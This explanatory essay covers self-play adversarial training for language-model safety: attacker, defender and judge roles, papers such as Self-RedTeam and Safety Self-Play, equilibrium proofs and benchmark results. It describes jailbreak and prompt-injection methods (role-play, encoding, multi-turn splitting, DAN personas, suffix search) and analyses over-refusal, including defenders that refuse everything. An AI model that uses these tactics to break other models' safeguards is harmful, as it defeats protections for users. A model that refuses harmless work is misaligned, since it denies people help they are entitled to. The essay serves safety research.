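# Can a model be its own best adversary in safety training?

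## Red teaming, self-play and how closely attacker and defender can be related

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, so that the developer can fix the fault before anyone exploits it. Most such inputs are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, for example by rewording the request or setting it inside a role-play. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority over it, such as a sentence planted in a web page that the model opens while doing a task for its user.

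Human testers once did nearly all red teaming. Developers now also train language models to write the attacks, and the attacking model is often a copy or close relative of the model under attack. Developers do this partly for convenience, since their own model is capable and already available. The choice also rests on a guess about where the target's weaknesses lie. A related model may be good at finding them, or it may share the target's blind spots and miss them.

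### The training loop

This kind of adversarial training has three roles. The attacker receives a goal, usually a short harmful request from a dataset, and writes a prompt meant to achieve it. The defender answers. The judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores whether the attack succeeded. A learning algorithm adjusts the attacker, the defender or both, and the next round uses the updated models. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed.

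Most recent systems make the adjustment by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant called GRPO. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and the algorithm converts each attempt's score r into an "advantage", (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group. An attempt becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt scores the same, because the defender stopped them all or fell for them all, the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. Learning therefore depends on the two sides being roughly matched, so Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone at first to keep the defender from dominating. They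 also add a KL penalty, which discourages drifting away from the original model's outputs.

Developers need to train the defender on harmless requests as well as attacks. A defender that refuses everything never fails a safety test, so developers limit over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, by rewarding helpful answers to them.

Developers also choose which models to train. Attacker-only training keeps the defender frozen, while co-training updates both models. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares the two, giving the attacker 24 updates in both cases and the defender 12 in co-training. Some schemes alternate, freezing one model while the other trains. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) updates both the attacker and the defender in every iteration, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026)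 also trains the judge.

### Origins

Self-play is much older than language models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and trace it from Arthur Samuel's early work on checkers to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Red teaming of language models relied at first on people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's manual programme. Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had replaced the human writer with Gopher, DeepMind's model of 280 billion parameters. Gopher wrote half a million questions, Gopher prompted to act as a chatbot answered them, and a small Gopher fine-tuned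 as a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", an early case of mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to one trick. Perez and colleagues suggested training both models jointly. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, did something close to that at Meta. They started attacker and target from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model of 65 billion parameters and trained them separately over four rounds, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The attacker trained on prompts that had worked, and the target trained on its own answers that reward models had rated both safe and helpful. The target's violation rate fell by up to 84.7%.

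### Degrees of relatedness

All three roles in the Gopher experiment came from one family of models. Later systems spread out over a range, from one model in two roles to complete strangers:

- One set of weights under two role prompts. The same model receives an instruction to attack in one call and an instruction to defend in the next. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built the best-known example, Self-RedTeam, and Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, built another.
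- Two adapters on one frozen model. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. If W stands for the frozen weights, the attacker runs on W + Δ_A and the defender on W + Δ_D, and training touches only the two Δs. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, proposed this arrangement as a repair to Self-RedTeam. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, extended it to attacks spread over several turns, with adapters that amount to well under 1% of the model.
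- Two copies trained apart. Both players begin with identical weights and then diverge, as in MART. When Paulus and colleagues defend Qwen2.5-7B, a second Qwen2.5-7B attacks it. For Llama 3.1 they had to start the attacker from an "abliterated" version, one with its refusal behaviour stripped out, because the ordinary model declined to write attacks.
- An older or larger sibling. Bullwinkel and colleagues set a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against the 7-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe, started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6.
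- An unrelated model. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* pairs a Qwen attacker with a Phi-4-mini defender, and *CHASE* (2026) pairs Hermes-4-14B with Llama-3.1-8B.

The categories in this list are less distinct than they look. Sibling models of different sizes usually share a developer, a training recipe and much of their training data, but no weights. Even unrelated models have probably trained on much of the same web text.

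Closeness also covers three things that can vary separately. Shared ancestry means the attacker and defender descend from the same starting weights, and so may have inherited the same faults. Shared updates means a training step for one role also changes the other. Query access means the attacker can send prompts to the defender and receive its responses, which is possible even if the two models are unrelated. Self-RedTeam combines shared ancestry with shared updates. Two adapters on a frozen model share ancestry but not updates, as do two copies trained separately. GPT-Red could send a limited number of queries to its targets and sometimes had access to their full transcripts and the probabilities they assigned to each token, none of which depends on the origin of its own weights.

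Published claims often don't separate the benefits of having access to the target from those of being related to it. Perez and colleagues, for example, use the term "access advantage" to cover an internal red team's ability to search the training data, read the target's gradients and weights, and use the target itself as the attacker. They expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find when it attacks. In their example, the attacker wrote a question about a specific entity whose email address the target had memorised. Shared ancestry could plausibly help in this way, but one example does not show how often it does, or whether an unrelated attacker with enough queries would have found the same address.

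Comparisons between systems have a similar difficulty. Paulus and colleagues stress that their attacker and defender share no parameters, but both start as identical Qwen models, so a win over Self-RedTeam is not evidence against using related attackers. Their method also differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards and learning algorithm. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the target in attacker-only training and a Qwen model as the defender in co-training, so ancestry and training mode change together. A clean test of ancestry would keep the goals, query budget and learning algorithm fixed and change only the attacker's starting model.

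The judge can also be related to the attacker and defender. In two of the three model families that La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues train, it is another instance of the frozen model that underlies both. For the third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, self-judging worked so badly that they used a Qwen model instead. A judge that shares the defender's model could miss the same harmful answers that the defender fails to recognise as harmful, which would make the measured ASR too low.

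### The game in a table

When both sides adapt, red teaming can be described as a game, which is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the simplest version, the judge gives the defender a reward r for each exchange and the attacker −r, so the attacker tries to minimise the average r that the defender tries to maximise.

Suppose attackers know three tricks, and a developer can train a defender thoroughly against only one of them. Role-play wraps a request in a story, encoding disguises it in a cipher, and splitting spreads it over several innocent-looking turns. The table gives invented payoffs for the attacker, with +1 for a reliable success, −1 for a reliable failure and 0 for even odds.

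| | Defence against role-play | Defence against encoding | Defence against splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Encoding attack | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Splitting attack | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. The attacker's best response to the defence against role-play is splitting, and the developer's best response to splitting is the defence against splitting. Encoding beats that defence, so the attacker switches to encoding and the developer trains against it. The attacker then switches to role-play, and the developer returns to its original defence. Each move was the best available against the current opponent, but after three rounds neither side is ahead. As the columns show, a developer who replaces the defence against role-play with the defence against splitting gains two points against splitting but loses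 one against each of the other tricks. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) states the general rule that in a fully cyclic game, every improvement against one opponent brings a loss against others.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No single attack and defence in the table form an equilibrium, but a pair of mixtures does. If the defender uses each defence a third of the time, every attack earns 0 on average, and if the attacker mixes its attacks equally, no defence does better than another. That average of 0 is the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent earns against it. A defender that always uses the role-play defence has an exploitability of 1, because splitting always beats it. Using that defence half the time and each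 of the others a quarter of the time reduces the exploitability to ¼, and the equal mixture reduces it to 0.

This number matters most for safety because a released model is in effect a fixed strategy, and outsiders can study it before choosing their attack. A low attack success rate (ASR) against the attacker from training doesn't show how well the defender will do against other attackers.

A game is non-transitive if A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Zhang and colleagues define the term for symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. An attacker and a defender have different strategies, but the game becomes symmetric if each model plays both roles. Suppose three models each specialise in using and stopping one trick, and every pair plays twice, swapping roles. The role-play specialist beats the encoding specialist, since its attack earns +1 and the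 reply earns 0. The encoding specialist beats the splitting specialist by the same margin, and the splitting specialist beats the role-play specialist. Ordinary self-play assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that, but *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in non-transitive games.

Real red teaming differs from the table in ways that affect what an equilibrium is worth. For example, a real defender can refuse everything. A fourth column for this defender would contain −1 in every row, and the developer would never switch away from it. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that a defender that always refuses is part of a Nash equilibrium in their own game if the game counts only safety on malicious requests and refusal is always safe. Reaching equilibrium in that game is therefore no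 evidence that the model is still useful.

The zero-sum assumption is also open to dispute. Paulus and colleagues point out that an attacker rewarded for every defender failure can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. *MAGIC* (2026) objects to modelling the contest as simultaneous and symmetric, because real interactions are sequential. The table still applies if each column stands for a way of training the defender rather than a single reply. But it cannot show whether real attacks form a cycle. If one practical defence stopped all three tricks and left the model helpful, the defender would have no reason to keep switching.

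Developers who train models this way don't yet know whether sharing weights or ancestry with the defender helps an attacker find weaknesses or hides the ones they have in common. They also don't know whether training the two together reaches a stable, safe end or keeps cycling without reaching one.

Liu and colleagues favour using one model as both attacker and defender, so that the defender learns while the attacker develops new attacks, with little extra computing. Paulus and colleagues want two separately trained models, because sharing one set of weights entangles aims that should conflict. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against many different defenders, because they found that an attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

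## The case for one model in both roles

Developers usually red-team a finished model, retrain it on what they find, and repeat the process later. Liu and colleagues argue that this leaves attackers adapted to an outdated version of the model, while defenders always lag behind new attacks. If one model plays both roles and learns from both in the same update, the attacker can train against each improvement in the defence as soon as it happens.

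A single model also gives the defender an opponent of its own level, because both roles draw on the same knowledge and skill. A developer who starts from a better model automatically gets a better attacker. Using one model saves memory too, since adding a second would either double the memory needed or force the developer to keep moving weights on and off the GPU.

Liu and colleagues also argue that if both players start as the same model, it can expose and correct its own blind spots, whereas an outside attacker would teach it to resist the kinds of attack that attacker tends to use. Wang and colleagues similarly hold that separating the roles makes weaknesses specific to one model harder to find. Both arguments depend on a model being able to attack faults that it may not recognise when it defends.

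### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu and colleagues presented Self-RedTeam at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. One exchange has five steps:

1. The training program draws a seed from 26,000 plain requests in a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half are harmful. The other half are harmless but similar in form: one seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, another for a program that reads public ones.
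2. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A rewritten harmful seed should look innocent but keep its intent. A rewritten harmless seed should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The defender answers. Both roles write out private reasoning before their visible text, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, acts as judge. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
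5. A fixed rule turns the labels into rewards.

Under the rule, the defender gains a set amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the attacker's total is the negative of the defender's, which is as follows.

| Prompt, according to the judge | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
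|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker scores highest when the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, but it also scores when the defender refuses a harmless one. Two smaller penalties are separate from this zero-sum reward. Both roles lose points for breaking the required format, and the attacker loses points if its rewrite turns a harmful seed prompt into a harmless one, or the reverse. The second penalty keeps the mix of harmful and harmless prompts balanced.

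The learning algorithm, Re++, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward and then normalises the result separately for each role. Suppose the defender is winning, so most of its rewards are close to +2 and most of the attacker's are close to −2. If the two roles were normalised together around an average of 0, almost every defence would look good and almost every attack bad, and training would discourage the attacker's best attempts along with its worst. Separate normalisation avoids this by comparing attacks only with other attacks. Liu and colleagues found it critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards.

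Training on the game alone made the models safer but worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary supervised training on 30,000 harmless requests, with answers and reasoning written by the starting model. This raised the score to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain, increasing the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 27.2% to 37.2%.

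### Results on five models

The table shows the full method's results on three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, and a Llama variant with its refusal behaviour removed. Figures are percentages before and after training. The four middle columns give the ASR on disguised harmful requests. DAN is a set of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without rules. The last column gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered.

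| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 51.7 → 33.0 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 54.0 → 23.9 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
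| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 93.7 → 39.6 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

Every attack success rate in the table fell by at least about a third. The abstract's larger improvement, up to 95%, matches the result of an easier test, in which Llama's rate on plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The last row shows that the method can restore refusal in a model that has almost none, though that model then refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests.

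WildGuard was the judge in training and also scored several of these tests, so the models might only have learned to get good scores from WildGuard. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the 7B Qwen with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scoring it with WildGuard. It did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 44.1% on WildJailbreak.

Some other defences cut attacks further but made the model much less useful. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training, lowered the 7B Qwen's WildJailbreak rate to 22.8%, but the share of harmless questions it answered in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. For Llama, that share fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful output, barely changed Qwen. On Llama, they did better than Self-RedTeam on DAN prompts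 (5.0% versus 21.3%) and worse on WildJailbreak (31.2% versus 19.2%), with little loss of helpfulness.

The gains were smaller against some attackers from outside the training loop. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns, with GPT-4o planning it and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the messages. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3B model, from 88% to 80% on the 7B and from 76% to 66% on the 14B. Liu and colleagues used only 50 harmful goals for this test, so the drop on the 7B model is four goals. Self-RedTeam did better against PAIR, which uses a language model to repeatedly refine a single prompt. PAIR's success rate fell by between 39% and 51% in relative terms.

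Other teams have re-tested the Qwen models. *MAGIC* reports that X-Teaming's success rate on the 7B model fell from 94.9% to 89.9% when a goal counted as achieved if any of ten strategies worked. The share of individual prompts that succeeded hardly changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. Single-turn attacks weakened more. The success rate of an attack that searches for harmful suffixes fell from 43.9% to 22.5%, although AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, still succeeded 66.9% of the time, down from 75.0%.

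Self-RedTeam helped on WildJailbreak in the re-tests, but by different amounts. For the 7B model, *MAGIC* reports a fall from 70.1% to 44.2%. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues measured a fall from 89.7% to 72.6%, less than half the improvement that Liu and colleagues report.

### What the comparisons isolate

To test whether it matters that the opponent changes during training, Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, using a fixed set of prompts and the same supervised data. These models soon became almost perfectly harmless on those prompts, but the 14B model still complied with 50.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play. Self-play also did better on WildGuardTest (8.0% against 12.2%) and HarmBench (6.4% against 8.4%), and about the same on DAN.

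Most of this advantage disappears for the 7B Qwen and Llama. Self-play remains ahead on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak but slightly behind on DAN and HarmBench. The two tests where it leads are the closest to its training, since WildJailbreak supplied the seeds and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the judge. The supervised data may partly explain the smaller advantage. When neither version used that data, the 7B Qwen's rate on DAN was 5.8% after self-play and 12.4% after defender-only training, with a similar gap on HarmBench.

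The comparison with the baseline also doesn't show why self-play helps. The only reinforcement learning prompts Liu and colleagues describe are WildJailbreak's plain requests, so the defender-only model seems to have trained without disguised attacks. If so, its weakness against them is unsurprising, and training it on a frozen attacker's rewrites might have closed some of the gap. Self-play also generates extra prompts, which gave the self-play model 50% more training samples.

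In attacker-only training, where the defender is frozen, the attacks became repetitive. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. One tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting, made up 86.3% of the attacker-only sample, while no tactic exceeded 29.8% under self-play. They also measured the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits, which equals n when n tactics are equally common. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for attacker-only training.

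A frozen defender never learns to stop a trick that works, so the attacker can keep using it instead of finding others. Self-play seems to preserve the variety of attacks more than it increases it. Liu and colleagues report that self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from attacker-only training, but only about 4% more diverse than those of the untrained starting model.

When Llama 3.1 played both roles, its attacker refused to write the attack 25.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the variant with its refusals removed and at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which can carry over to the attacking role through the shared weights, but they note that the defender still improved. Llama also depended more on the private reasoning. When trained without the supervised data, it answered 85.2%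 of the suspicious-looking harmless requests if it could reason first and 52.8% if it could not.

The claim that self-play needs little extra compute is well supported. Self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for defender-only training, and the increase on the 7B Qwen was similar, at 44%. When training included the supervised data, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama, and self-play took about 15% longer on Qwen. Each run fitted on four H200 GPUs, and self-play needed no more memory than the baseline.

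None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using one model in both roles. Both baselines remove the moving opponent, and two separate models trained together would have one too.

### Safety Self-Play and its memory of failures

Wang and colleagues did run that comparison. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model as attacker and defender, but with a simpler reward. A judge gives each response a score S from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful goal). The defender receives (5 − S)/4 and the attacker (S − 1)/4, so the two rewards add up to 1.

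Safety Self-Play's main addition is experience replay, which means training again on stored examples. Ordinary self-play trains only on the latest exchanges, so a model can lose a defence that it no longer needs against its current attacker. Safety Self-Play keeps two pools of failures, one for goals on which the attacker's reward fell below 0.5 and one for attack prompts on which the defender's reward did. It regularly draws examples from both pools, scores them again with the current model, and removes any that now earn at least 0.5.

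A formula decides which failures come back first. If a stored item last earned reward r and has come up n times, and its pool holds N items, its priority is

(1 − r) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1)).

The first term favours bad failures and the second favours items the model has rarely revisited. In a pool of 80 items, roughly the size the pools reached in training, a complete failure (r = 0) that has been revisited seven times has a priority of about 2.05. A milder failure (r = 0.25) that has never been revisited has a priority of about 3.71, so it goes first. Game-playing programs use the same kind of rule, called an upper confidence bound, to balance promising moves against unexplored ones.

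On the 7B Qwen, six standard attacks succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time before training and between 1.3% and 3.0% afterwards. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of Safety Self-Play (Qwen2.5-7B) | Range of ASR over six attacks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.3–3.0% |
| Random choice of stored failures | 3.5–4.8% |
| No replay | 4.3–5.8% |
| Two separate models | 4.9–7.1% |

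Replay therefore accounts for about three percentage points, and self-play without replay removed most of the successful attacks. The priority formula helps less consistently. On Mistral, random choice did slightly better than the formula against three of the six attacks.

The last row is direct evidence for using one model. Splitting the roles made the defender worse against every attack, on Qwen and on the three other models in the experiment. The cause could be the shared knowledge that supporters emphasise, or it could be that a single model learns from both roles' examples while each separate model learns from only one role's. The result also comes from a single system, with one set of rewards and one learning algorithm.

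Without replay, the two roles' rewards mirrored each other and kept swinging around 0.5, but with replay both tended to rise. The rewards from any one exchange still add up to 1, so both can rise only if each role is improving on different examples, such as its own stored failures. Wang and colleagues interpret the swings as repeated forgetting, which is relevant to whether joint training settles at all.

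These low attack rates came with a loss of ability. The 7B Qwen's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 84.8% to 78.0% on HumanEval, a coding test. Self-RedTeam, with its supervised data, left MMLU unchanged but weakened the same model's ability to follow detailed formatting instructions. Safety Self-Play's effect on over-refusal is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model. The trained Qwen refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, fewer than with any of the four rival defences in the comparison.

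### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for training both roles. Their theorem uses a simpler reward than the one in their experiments. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal, which counts as safe but unhelpful, earns 0. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward. According to the theorem, if the two players are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

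The proof is by contradiction. It is simplest for a defender that always gives the same response to the same prompt:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium there is some prompt to which the defender responds unsafely, for a reward of −1.
2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender's average reward at −1, the lowest possible value.
3. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing strategy. Its actual strategy must therefore already hold the defender at −1.
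4. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 against any attacker. That is better than −1, so the defender would gain by changing, and the pair was not at equilibrium after all.

The conclusion covers every prompt the attacker could send, including those it never does. If the attacker cannot write a certain kind of prompt, such as a meaningless string of characters or an attack spread over several turns, step 2 does not apply and the conclusion does not cover that kind. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so the theorem does not rule out harmful answers that the judge mistakes for harmless ones.

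Self-RedTeam's actual rewards include the extra terms for format and faithful rewriting. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which strategies the players may use, and conclude that the theorem's proof still holds unchanged. However, one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which excludes the defender in step 4 that refuses everything. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely could replace it, but the proof would then also require the assumption that the model can tell the two kinds apart.

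The proof doesn't depend on the two roles sharing a model, so it supports two separate players equally well. Sharing a model even complicates the proof, because steps 2 and 4 change one player's strategy without changing the other's. La Malfa and colleagues point out that shared updates make this impossible, and the case for separate weights starts from the same point.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They observe that by the end of training, the defender almost always responded harmlessly to its own attacker. But the same method left the 7B Qwen answering 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests unsafely, so either training stopped short of an equilibrium or the attacker could not write prompts of that kind.

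### Refusing everything as an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues show that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium in the theorem's simplified game too. Suppose the defender refuses everything and the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than a refusal. A refusal always earns 0, so the average reward is 0 and the attacker cannot lower it by sending different prompts, nor can the defender raise it by answering the ones it receives.

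A perfect defender, which refuses malicious requests and gives the best possible help with everything else, also forms an equilibrium with this attacker. Its average reward is 0 as well, since the attacker never sends anything that deserves help. We therefore could not tell which defender the training produced from the rewards in play against this attacker.

Self-RedTeam addresses this objection by including harmless seeds, which Liu and colleagues added specifically to stop the defender from learning to refuse everything. With the illustrative rewards of 1 and an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on the harmful half and 0 on the harmless half, for an average of 1. A defender that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. Refusing everything is therefore no longer a best response, and the equilibrium disappears.

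The reply works as long as the attacker keeps sending harmless prompts and the judge labels them correctly. The attacker can avoid sending them by rewriting prompts unfaithfully, which incurs a penalty, and its faithfulness did fall markedly in the attacker-only runs. In practice, the safeguard has mostly worked. After full training, all three Qwen models still answered more than 96% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, though Llama's results were weaker.

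Safety Self-Play's rewards have no such protection. The method trains only on harmful goals, and a refusal earns the defender the maximum reward of 1. Refusing everything is therefore a best response to every possible attacker.

### Defenders that answer at random

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. The proof still works for such a defender, but *MAGIC* points out that the guarantee then covers only the average reward for each prompt.

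Suppose the defender answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, for a reward of −1, and safely the rest of the time, for a reward of 0.5. The average reward is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is above 0 and so consistent with the theorem. Someone who sent the prompt ten times would still have about a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

Such a defender can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a different prompt, for which refusal is the best reply, and the defender refuses it and safely answers everything else except the vulnerable prompt. The defender's average reward is then 0. Switching to the vulnerable prompt would raise that average to 0.05, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The defender has no reason to fix its behaviour on that prompt, because the attacker never sends it.

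*MAGIC* closes this gap by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind that suits its sequential version of the game. The defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker must choose the best prompts it can against such a defender.

To prove safety, let M be the highest reward that any answer to a given prompt can earn. A safe refusal is always available, so M is at least 0. A best reply must average M, which requires every answer the defender might give to earn exactly M, since a single worse answer would lower the average. Every answer the defender might give therefore earns at least 0 and is safe. In the example, the defender that is unsafe 30% of the time is not giving a best reply, because it earns 0.05 and would earn 0.5 by always giving the safe answer.

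The same condition rules out a defender that refuses everything, if a helpful answer to at least one prompt earns more than a refusal. A subgame-perfect defender must give a best reply to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends, so it has to help wherever helping earns more reward.

This stronger guarantee depends on a stronger assumption, that the defender replies perfectly to every prompt. Because the definition already requires this, the proof does not involve the attacker. In training, the defender learns from only some prompts, and its behaviour on the rest depends on how well it generalises. *MAGIC* describes an exact solution as generally out of reach for large language models and approximates one by training the two players in turn. Ordinary sampling also gives every possible answer some probability, so a model that uses it can make unsafe answers very rare but cannot satisfy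 the condition exactly.

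## The case for giving attacker and defender separate weights

In self-play with one model, training rewards the same weights for breaking a defence and for holding it. Both *MAGIC* and Paulus and colleagues object to this conflict. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues predict that the model will settle on a compromise between the two roles and perform neither well. Critics add that a model trained to be safe may refuse to write attacks, and that a model that writes them on request may be unsafe to release as a defender.

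### How the two roles' updates can interfere

Suppose V is the defender's average reward and −V the attacker's. The model's weights affect V through both the attacks it writes and the answers it gives. Let g_D be the gradient of V through the answers alone, which is the direction to change the weights to improve the defence fastest if the attacks stayed the same. Let g_A be the gradient of −V through the attacks alone, which points towards better attacks on an unchanged defence.

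With separate weights, a training step of size η moves the attacker by ηg_A and the defender by ηg_D. With shared weights, both roles move by η(g_A + g_D). A small move changes a role's reward by the dot product of the move and that role's gradient. With shared weights, the attacker's reward against the old defender therefore changes by ηg_A·(g_A + g_D) = η(‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_D), where ‖g_A‖ is the length of g_A. The table lists the changes for all the cases, divided by η, with values for the example g_A = (1, 0) and g_D = (−0.6, 0.8).

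| Pairing | Whose gain | Separate weights | Shared weights | Example, separate | Example, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker, old defender | Attacker | ‖g_A‖² | ‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_D | 1 | 0.4 |
| Old attacker, new defender | Defender | ‖g_D‖² | ‖g_D‖² + g_A·g_D | 1 | 0.4 |
| New attacker, new defender | Defender | ‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖² | ‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖² | 0 | 0 |

Both gradients in the example have length 1 and their dot product is −0.6, so sharing weights reduces each role's progress by 60%. The last row doesn't show this loss because, when the new players meet, the attacker's shortfall helps the defender exactly as much as the defender's own shortfall hurts it. A developer who watches only the score between the current players would therefore see the same change with shared weights as with separate ones. To detect the loss, they would need cross-play, testing a new version of one role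 against an old version of the other.

Sharing weights can even make the role with the smaller gradient worse. If g_A shrinks to (0.5, 0), the attacker's change is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the step weakens its attacks, while the defender still gains 0.7. But if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, sharing helps both roles. With g_A = (1, 0) and g_D = (0.6, 0.8), each gains 1.6, compared with 1 under separate weights. Either sign is plausible. Knowing what makes a request harmful could help a model both disguise such requests and recognise them, but learning to refuse harmful topics could stop it from writing attacks about them.

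These formulas assume steps small enough for a first-order approximation, plain gradient ascent with one step size for both roles, exactly opposite rewards, and no KL penalty. Unequal step sizes would leave part of g_A·g_D in the last row, and the training score would show some of the effect.

La Malfa and colleagues also express the interference as a product, but of different gradients. In their version, each role's objective depends on the weights through both the attacks and the answers. In a zero-sum game the attacker's objective is then the defender's with the sign reversed, so the full gradients, g_D − g_A and g_A − g_D, always point in opposite directions. Their product is negative even in the example where sharing helps both roles, so it doesn't show whether the roles interfere. The paper's training update, however, uses the role-wise gradients. Two full gradients would add up to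 zero and leave the model unchanged.

They also worry about what they call self-consistency, where a shared model learns to avoid writing prompts it already withstands. But a separate attacker would also learn to drop failed attacks, so sharing weights adds a problem only if the change in the attacks also changes the defender's answers, or vice versa.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a special training design in which the two roles' advantages cancel exactly. The training program scores the same output once in each role and normalises the scores together, so the advantages are r/σ and −r/σ, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Self-RedTeam avoids this because its roles write different texts and its algorithm normalises their rewards separately.

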